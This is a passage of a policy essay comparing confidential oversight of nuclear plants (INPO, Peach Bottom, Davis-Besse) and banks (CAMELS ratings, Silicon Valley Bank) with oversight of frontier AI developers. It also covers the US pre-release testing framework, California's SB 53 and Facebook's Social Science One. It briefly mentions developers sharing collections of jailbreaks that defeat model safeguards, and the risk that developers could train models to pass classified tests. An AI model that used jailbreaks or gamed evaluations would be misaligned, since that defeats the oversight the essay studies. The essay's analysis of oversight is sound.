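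The closest equivalent to a pilot in an AI company is the engineer who sees an agent do something it should not. A neutral body could accept reports directly from engineers, remove the names of the engineer and the company, and alert every developer that might have the same problem. Engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so they would need protection from their employer instead. The body should publish each alert with the response it received, leaving out hazardous details, so outsiders could see which warnings nobody had acted on.

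## Confidential peer evaluation of US nuclear plants

The companies that run US nuclear power plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that rates each member's plants in confidence. It sends evaluators into the plants and pushes the owners to fix the problems they find. NASA's reporting system, by contrast, can warn an airline about a hazard but cannot inspect the airline or press it to improve. INPO's members fund it, so it is not independent of the industry, but no single company controls it.

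### Hostages of one another

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped serious damage. The crew at Three Mile Island had never been told what was learned from that incident.

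The utilities founded INPO later in 1979, partly to circulate such lessons and partly to protect themselves, because an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits this shared danger with a surprisingly successful form of self-regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives a similar account in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, writing that the industry gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members.

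The companies also share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must contribute. The commentator Devanney considers this shared liability the main reason the industry acted so quickly.

### Ratings, peers and premiums

An evaluation team combines INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other utilities. The team usually spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators at work, reading records and interviewing staff. It presents its findings to the company's senior executives at an exit meeting, and a confidential report follows. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, traditionally from 1 (the best) to 5. It evaluates most plants about every two years but returns sooner to plants it has concerns about.

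INPO's president reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives in a closed session at their annual conference. An executive who might dismiss an inspector's criticism then has to face the people who would help pay for an accident. Other parts of the conference are less private. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the NRC's chair, David Wright, speaking at the November 2025 conference.

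A bad rating also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned insurer, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. It has required companies to let it see their evaluation reports. Devanney thinks a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

These arrangements weaken a key assumption of the pressure hypothesis, that a company has little reason to fix a fault the public has not heard about. INPO's members face pressure from competitors' executives and an insurer even when nothing is made public. But the public hears about ratings selectively. The electrical workers' union IBEW announced that Arkansas Nuclear One had risen from a 3 to a 1, whereas a plant that falls to a 3 has no reason to advertise it.

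### What the regulator may see

NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations, but usually without taking copies for the agency's files. An agreement reproduced in Law Insider's *INPO ACTIVITIES Sample Clauses* let them read reports on plants under construction, either at the plant site or at INPO's Atlanta offices. In a 2010 agreement, the NRC promised to control the distribution of any documents INPO gives it and to do its best to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

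*Nuclear regulation*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC also did not routinely use them as grounds for regulatory action. However, the NRC had occasionally issued no safety notice of its own because INPO had already alerted the industry, which meant that plant operators got the warning but people living nearby did not.

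Some of those neighbours objected to the arrangement. Walsh, the co-chair of a group that wanted to close the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York, complained to the government that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog and was eliminating the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. The NRC's separate inspections address part of this complaint, but they do not give the neighbours access to INPO's opinion of the plant.

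### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's private dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, are publicly documented in unusual detail. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a member of the company's board a confidential 12-page letter setting out three years of warnings. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the NRC with a covering note saying he saw "no new substantive issues" in it (Austin, 1988). The NRC's copy of the letter was later released through a freedom of information request.

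| Evaluation | What INPO told the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Performance was declining, and managers were unwilling to enforce standards | Drew up an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | Rating of 5; standards were "unacceptably low" | Reacted defensively, which prompted a special letter from INPO |
| October 1986 | Rating of 4; some improvement, but many incidents due to weak supervision | Reorganised its nuclear managers |
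| September 1987, after the shutdown | Rating of 5; many of the same problems | Reorganised again; the chief executive asked why INPO was still listing problems |

INPO had correctly identified a management failure more than two years before the shutdown. Its letter does not suggest that its evaluators knew how badly discipline had broken down in the control room, and operators are unlikely to sleep on duty while inspectors are present. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and raise standards. The engineers complained to management about the operators' conduct and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

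The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. It no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). People the company interviewed afterwards described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights. One recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

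The NRC had also criticised Peach Bottom, in a public assessment in June 1986 that described sloppy work, complacency and defensive management. The operators' behaviour did not change in the following nine months, so INPO's secrecy may not explain the delay in shutting the plant down. The shutdown required witnesses to the misconduct and an agency with the power to act on what they said. Publishing INPO's much blunter ratings might have brought it forward, but this case does not show whether it would have.

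INPO became more forceful once the reactors were idle. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because the company had not changed its approach to management. In December the company refused to let INPO see its interviews about the sleeping operators. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the company let one INPO manager read the interviews.

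In its January letter, INPO argued that the company had punished its operators but held nobody at headquarters accountable for the failure. INPO also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC's most senior officials. The Red Cross similarly approaches third parties in private before it considers speaking publicly. Within months, the chief executive, James Everett, retired early and Austin resigned.

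Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, portrays INPO as a powerful force for change. INPO helped to remove the head of a company it inspected, which few private inspectors have done. But it succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant. Before that, while the reactors were still earning money, more than two years of private warnings had failed.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

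The corrosion had been developing for years. Staff had seen deposits of boric acid on the lid and had not removed them all, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters inside the containment building. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors recognised that the lid was corroding. After other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC drafted an order in late 2001 to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait until mid-February. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC during those discussions, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

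The public inspectors and INPO's evaluators both missed the hole, and both depended too heavily on the company's account of a part of the plant that people rarely see. Secrecy cannot explain the public inspectors' failure, and publishing INPO's reports would not have revealed a fault that its evaluators had not found. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer's records has the same weakness, even if it can publish its findings. INPO's secrecy does prevent outsiders from learning whether its evaluators had noticed the deposits and how hard they had pressed the company about them. The case is also evidence against relying on shared risk alone, because FirstEnergy postponed the inspection even though its competitors had a great deal to lose from an accident at Davis-Besse.

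### Two court rulings on voluntary secrets

INPO also circulates incident reports so that other plants can avoid the same mistakes. It gives them to the NRC on condition that the agency does not pass them on. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested some of these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

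In 1991 a panel of three appeal judges sought evidence for the candour hypothesis, asking for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court withdrew that ruling before the question was settled. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering more. Five years later, the judges in the McDonnell Douglas ombuds case would not accept a similar argument without proof.

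The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could now hide information by arranging for the companies to submit it voluntarily. They alleged that the NRC had planned to make incident reporting compulsory until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the law does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that a company could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

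The 1992 ruling kept a stricter test for information that companies must hand over. To withhold it, an agency generally had to show that releasing it would make such information harder to obtain in future or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on stores' food stamp sales, the Supreme Court abolished the competitive harm requirement. Commercial information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

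An AI developer that gives a federal agency a safety report under such a promise therefore does not have to show that publication would help its rivals, so an embarrassing finding may be as well protected as a trade secret. But since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee that releasing a document would harm an interest the exemption protects before they withhold it, and this requirement may restore part of the old test.

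### Safer plants, uncertain causes

US nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began its work. In 1980 the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s the average was below one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but a plant that rarely breaks down puts less strain on its safety equipment and its operators.

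INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the plants' improvement, but nobody can say how much. After Three Mile Island the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and stationed inspectors at every plant. Utilities gained experience, closed some poor performers and sold other plants to specialist operators. Changes in electricity markets made breakdowns more expensive for many owners. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members. Someone with access to INPO's files could check whether plants that received a bad rating then improved faster than similar plants that narrowly avoided one.

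New reactor companies may soon allow a comparison between INPO members and non-members. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join INPO, but TerraPower has joined (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

### The Frontier Model Forum

Like the operators of US nuclear plants, the leading AI developers are a small group that a single disaster could discredit. Their closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. In March 2025 they agreed to share information in confidence about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information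 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use the shared information only for safety and security, and that the system has to comply with antitrust law.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Forum says the exchange has made members' models safer, but its updates don't describe a specific fix. It also argues that companies would share less if sharing meant they had to report to a regulator, much as the NRC and INPO argued in court. The system resembles INPO's incident reports, but it has no equivalent of INPO's visiting teams, ratings or closed meeting of chief executives.

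Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers are undecided. Meta is not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The founders would still share the consequences of an accident at Meta but have no say over its safety.

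AI developers have less reason than nuclear utilities to help one another. Most utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by showing a distant company how to run its plant better. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. They also don't need the kind of operating licence that nuclear plants need. The companies first wanted federal oversight of their new authority, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California's latest proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies. These measures would come closer to the power that the NRC used at Peach Bottom.

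## Bank examiners and supervisory secrecy

US bank regulators keep their ratings of banks private, as INPO does with nuclear plants, but they can punish a bank that ignores them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited them as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Bank examiners have far more power than those evaluators but publish much less of what they find. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, examiners had privately told managers about many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make them fix the problems in time.

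### Private findings and public orders

Three federal agencies examine banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. The largest have a dedicated team year-round, often based in the bank's offices. According to the Fed, these teams regularly meet managers, read internal reports on risk and share information with other regulators. They also run the same examination at several banks to see when one bank's practices are worse than its competitors'.

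Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects, whose initials give the CAMELS system its name: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. The overall rating is not an average, so one dangerous weakness can worsen it. A poor rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and prevent it from expanding. Regulators proposed changes to the system in 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*.

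When examiners find a fault, they can respond with increasing force:

1. They send the bank a private finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention".
2. They ask the board to accept an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding, which usually stays private too.
3. They issue a formal order. A bank that violates it risks fines or the loss of its deposit insurance.

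Regulators must publish final formal orders, but examination reports and ratings remain secret. They belong to the regulator even when they are in the bank's files, and the bank may not show them to its shareholders. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. A listed bank must still tell investors about important facts, such as large losses on its bonds, but it may not tell them that examiners consider its managers incompetent.

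### Candour and bank runs

Regulators defend this secrecy partly with the candour hypothesis. Supervision involves constant informal discussion, and bank managers might send every question to their lawyers if they expected the answers to become public. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning and recognised a privilege for examiners' opinions and recommendations. The privilege is weaker than the ICRC's, because a judge can override it when someone has a good enough reason to see the documents.

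The other official reason is the fear of bank runs. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in and cannot recover it all at once. Depositors who hear that examiners have given their bank a rating of 4 may withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. A bank that could have fixed its problems might then fail within days.

AI developers face no close equivalent to a bank run. Customers who leave a developer after a bad safety report reduce its income, but they do not make its models more dangerous. The risk that attackers will exploit a published weakness is a better reason for secrecy, but it mostly disappears once the developer has fixed the weakness. Nor does that risk justify withholding an evaluator's opinion that management has been careless.

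### What changed when regulators had to publish their orders

Before 1989 even formal orders were secret. The FDIC proposed publishing them in 1985, after the failure of Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the proposal. It stalled until August 1989, when Congress required publication in response to a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans.

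Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, used this change to compare regulators' behaviour with and without publicity. Their main difficulty was finding the secret orders. When a regulator lifted an old order after August 1989, it published a notice with the bank's name and the date of the original order. The researchers used these notices to reconstruct which banks had received orders in the four years before the law changed.

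They found that publicity led regulators to issue more orders and intervene sooner. An earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), estimated that regulators were about five times as likely to issue an order once they had to publish it. Regulators also relied more on weaknesses that outsiders could see in a bank's accounts. The table compares a bank at the 75th percentile on each measure with one at the 25th, and shows how many times as likely the first bank was to receive an order.

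| Measure | Orders secret | Orders published |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets in default | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital ratio | About 1 | 0.55 |
| Profitability | About 1 | 0.76 |

Before 1989, when orders were secret, well-capitalised banks were about as likely to receive one as poorly capitalised banks, but afterwards they were about half as likely.

Depositors reacted as the banks had feared, though usually without a run. Total deposits at banks with orders were 3.2% to 7% lower than they would have been under secrecy, and uninsured deposits fell sharply. The fall was larger where the press covered the order. Capital ratios improved modestly, by 12% of a standard deviation, as did asset quality, by 20% of a standard deviation.

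Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) also found that banks failed sooner despite these improvements. Closing a hopeless bank early can save the insurance fund money, but losing depositors can destroy a bank that might have recovered. The study does not settle how often each happened.

The researchers probably missed some early orders, which would exaggerate the increase after 1989. An order that a regulator issued in 1985 and lifted in 1988, for example, left no public notice. The savings and loan crisis and other parts of the new law could also have made regulators stricter. The researchers tested several such explanations, and their results held. Intervention also came sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. A change in national policy alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so publicity probably had an effect of its own.

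The study supports the pressure hypothesis in an unexpected way, because publicity changed the behavior of the inspectors as well as that of the banks. Regulators who act in secret can postpone a difficult decision without anyone blaming them. The same could be true of an evaluator who works quietly inside an AI company.

Publication had drawbacks for regulators' work too. Their orders became longer and more complicated, with more boilerplate. They also relied more on public signs of trouble, perhaps because bankers told them less in private, as the candour hypothesis predicts, or because they wanted reasons that outsiders would accept. The study did not measure what bankers told examiners, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not directly examine the effects of publishing ordinary findings and ratings, which have stayed secret.

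### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the deposits of many technology companies and had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank, including examiners' findings that would normally have stayed secret. SVB and its parent company had 31 open findings when the bank failed, not counting four about consumer protection. Examiners had marked 12 of the 31 as needing immediate attention. Six of the 31, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity, including the bank's stress tests and its plan for raising cash in an emergency.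 In three findings from May 2022, examiners criticised the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme.

The examiners had therefore found some of the right problems but had not understood how dangerous those problems were. Only one open finding dealt with the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk, and the examiners sent it in November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed. About a dozen others concerned computer systems and data security. SVB also kept a satisfactory rating for liquidity even after the findings of November 2021.

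The examiners were also slow to use their powers. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought senior policymakers would not support it. In 2022 they began preparing a second memorandum, this one about risk management, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed more than seven months later. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this.

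Some of the delay came from the way the Fed organised its work. SVB moved to the team for large banks in 2021, after its assets passed $100 billion, and the Fed assembled much of that team only after the move. Leaders in Washington had worried that examiners might apply the tougher standards too early. From 2016 to 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3%. The officials in Washington who checked the examiners' work had access to the secret findings but still missed the problem. They rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year, and in 2022 they praised the SVB team's ability.

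The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make large-bank supervisors consider future risks as well as financial indicators. In October 2026 the Fed announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions. It also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Higher thresholds could leave a fast-growing bank like SVB under lighter supervision for longer.

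It is hard to say whether publishing the findings would have saved SVB. Its financial statements already showed its bond losses and its unusually large share of uninsured deposits, and most investors did not react until March 2023. A liquidity finding published in November 2021 would have come before interest rates rose, when the bank could have raised money more easily, but it might also have started the run earlier. Secrecy did not prevent the run, and it deprived customers of a warning that might have persuaded them to spread their deposits among several banks.

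### Examiners who defer to the bank

Examiners who spend years inside one bank may come to see its problems as its managers do. This is one form of what economists call regulatory capture, in which an agency starts serving the industry it is supposed to control. In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. The staff Beim interviewed described a culture in which people avoided disagreeing with their superiors and deferred too much to banks. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and doing more to encourage them.

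The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander meet European capital rules. The senior Fed official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman's managers, one of his colleagues suggested telling them that the examiners' questions were not necessarily criticism, because he did not want to discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. He worried about this even though he had a legal right to the information. METR, which has no such right, has admitted to a similar worry about companies.

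Segarra said her superiors also pressed her to soften her conclusion that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. The recordings come from a single team, so they cannot show how common this deference was, but they match what Beim's interviewees had said about the New York Fed three years earlier.

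Staff moves between regulators and banks create a further risk. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed for Goldman in 2014 and obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there. He pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and $36.3 million to the Fed. Waiting periods and staff rotation can reduce such risks, but agencies don't apply them consistently. In June 2026 the congressional audit office repeated its concern that the FDIC does not require its case managers to rotate, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

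Examiners at SVB criticised the bank repeatedly but believed that their own leaders would not support stronger action, so capture does not explain everything that went wrong there. An AI evaluator could face similar pressure from its own management if its future work depends on a developer's goodwill.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC story, reports an objection from Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. Bank regulators can order a large bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed can investigate and report but cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see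 and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that evaluators have no veto. He said they can still find risks that a developer has missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. That is useful when managers do not know about a danger, but much less so when they know and have decided to accept it.

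METR's daily access at Anthropic is fairly similar to a bank examiner's, but the two differ in their power and in what they can publish. METR can publish its conclusions, whereas a Fed examiner who published a bank's rating could face prosecution. METR therefore has to rely partly on public pressure where bank regulators can issue orders. If a company can redact most of the evidence, as METR reported in November 2026, outsiders have less information to use in applying that pressure.

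Adding legal powers would not solve every problem. Hill pointed out that bank supervision failed to prevent major collapses, and that its cost favours large firms over small competitors. The SVB examiners had access, a list of faults and the authority to act, and they still waited too long. Fixed deadlines might have helped more than greater access. A rule could require examiners to take stronger action if a bank has not corrected an urgent problem within six months, or to record publicly that they have granted an extension.

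### The US framework for testing models before release

The US government also began confidential oversight of AI models in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cybersecurity abilities. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". They can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs the classified testing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing centre, should lead the evaluations instead.

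The order says it creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security notes that it cites no law that would authorise one. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. A developer that refuses to cooperate cannot know whether the government will restrict its next model.

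The administration finished the framework around the end of July but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

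Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few key categories of documents. On 30 October the government said it would withhold everything it had found in them, a total of 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
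| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" allowed early access to a model | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

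Banking is a poor precedent for this degree of secrecy because the public can read the rules for bank examiners but not those of the AI framework. Regulators keep their findings about a particular bank confidential, but they publish the rating system, the examination manual and the laws that give them their powers. Anyone can therefore work out what examiners are supposed to check and criticise them if they fail to check it.

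The government has good reasons to keep the cybersecurity tests classified, because developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the rest. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers would know whether to expect a review. It also describes one bill in Congress that would add independent audits and another that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. Even members of Congress would struggle to judge the current system without knowing which models it covers or what happens when one fails.

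### California's confidential filings

California also receives private information from AI developers, but under a law that anyone can read. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models the public may never see. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office they will follow another reasonable schedule.

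Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The filings are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk.

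Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No report was due by early December 2026, so outsiders could not yet tell whether the filings had led the state to act. The report need not cover the summaries of internal risk. A developer could tell California every quarter that a model used only by its staff was becoming more dangerous, and SB 53 would not require the state to tell the public.

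The state is weaker than a bank regulator mainly because it receives the developer's own summary, and SB 53 does not place examiners inside the company to check it. The threat of a fine for lying is therefore useful only if someone discovers the lie. An evaluator with access to internal records could compare the summary with the underlying assessment, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

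Combining the incident reports protects companies, but it could make the annual report nearly useless. With so few developers filing, the office may have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous. It could still publish how many summaries it received on time, how often it asked companies for more information and how many of those requests they answered. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret, and they would show whether the state government was reading the filings.

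## Social Science One and access to Facebook's data

In 2018 Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One, an organisation of academics, to help researchers study Facebook's effects on elections and democracy. Academics may publish whatever they find but rarely get to see a company's confidential records, while people who do see them, such as bank examiners, usually may not publish them. King and Persily tried to get around this by giving one group access to the confidential records and leaving another free to publish.

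### Two groups of academics

King and Persily designed the partnership with Facebook a few days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold data about Facebook users to a political consultancy in breach of an agreement with the company. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019), they write that a company may let a researcher see everything or publish freely, but not both. Consultants who sign non-disclosure agreements get the information but need the company's approval to publish. Independent academics need no approval but lack the data, and often the knowledge of internal systems needed to interpret it.

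The design splits the work as follows.

| | Core members of the commission | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All the data and internal information they need | Datasets that the commission has chosen |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | A standard agreement on using the data |
| Publication | Only with the company's approval | No approval needed |
| Money | Fees from charitable foundations | Grants from the same foundations |

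The core members are senior academics, who can more easily give up publishing. They learn what data the company holds, decide which questions it could answer, and make the final choice among research proposals. They can turn down a proposal that touches on a secret lawsuit without revealing that the lawsuit exists. The company has no say over individual researchers or their papers.

Social Science One also had a duty to tell the public, without asking Facebook, if the company withheld information it had agreed to provide. This is stricter than the ICRC's escalation rule, which permits public condemnation but never requires it. Facebook still kept considerable power. It helped to appoint the two chairs, agreed the general topic and could step in if a project risked a lawsuit or threatened privacy, proprietary information or the company's "competitive standing". That last ground is broad, because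 almost any embarrassing finding could damage a company's competitive standing.

In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) thought the model was reasonable for highly sensitive personal data but unnecessary for much other data. They warned against letting efforts to get a company's whole archive delay access to part of it.

### Twenty months of delay

King and Persily expected to have the first dataset ready in about two months, but it took twenty. They write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over its increasingly cautious view of privacy law and waiting for it to build systems for sharing data safely. Facebook sometimes argued that EU data protection law and its own settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data about individuals,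 even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica.

An anonymous source disputed the legal explanation, telling BuzzFeed News that Facebook was pulling back because it worried about what researchers might find. Facebook said its concerns were privacy, security and compliance. The fine shows that the legal risk was real, but a company afraid of the findings would have given the same reasons.

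On 27 August 2019, the eight foundations funding the research gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest of the promised data, and recommended winding the programme down if it did not (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). The 83 scholars they were funding had received only part of the data, and some could not complete their projects.

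Poynter (2019) dates a partial release to mid-September. A smaller dataset that Social Science One announced covered about 32 million web addresses but recorded only how often people had shared them publicly, so researchers could not use it to find out how many people had seen a false story. In December, the project's European advisers and both chairs called the situation "untenable" in a joint statement published through Social Science One, and said the funders had begun to withdraw. They asked the platforms to put their legal objections in writing, which would have let other lawyers test them.

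Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses, including how many people had viewed, clicked and shared each one. *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020) announced access for 60 researchers at 30 universities. The data arrived two months after King and Persily used their right to complain publicly, but Facebook had been working on the release for more than a year, so the complaint may have made little difference. Facebook kept its promise not to choose the researchers or approve their papers.

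### How added noise protects users

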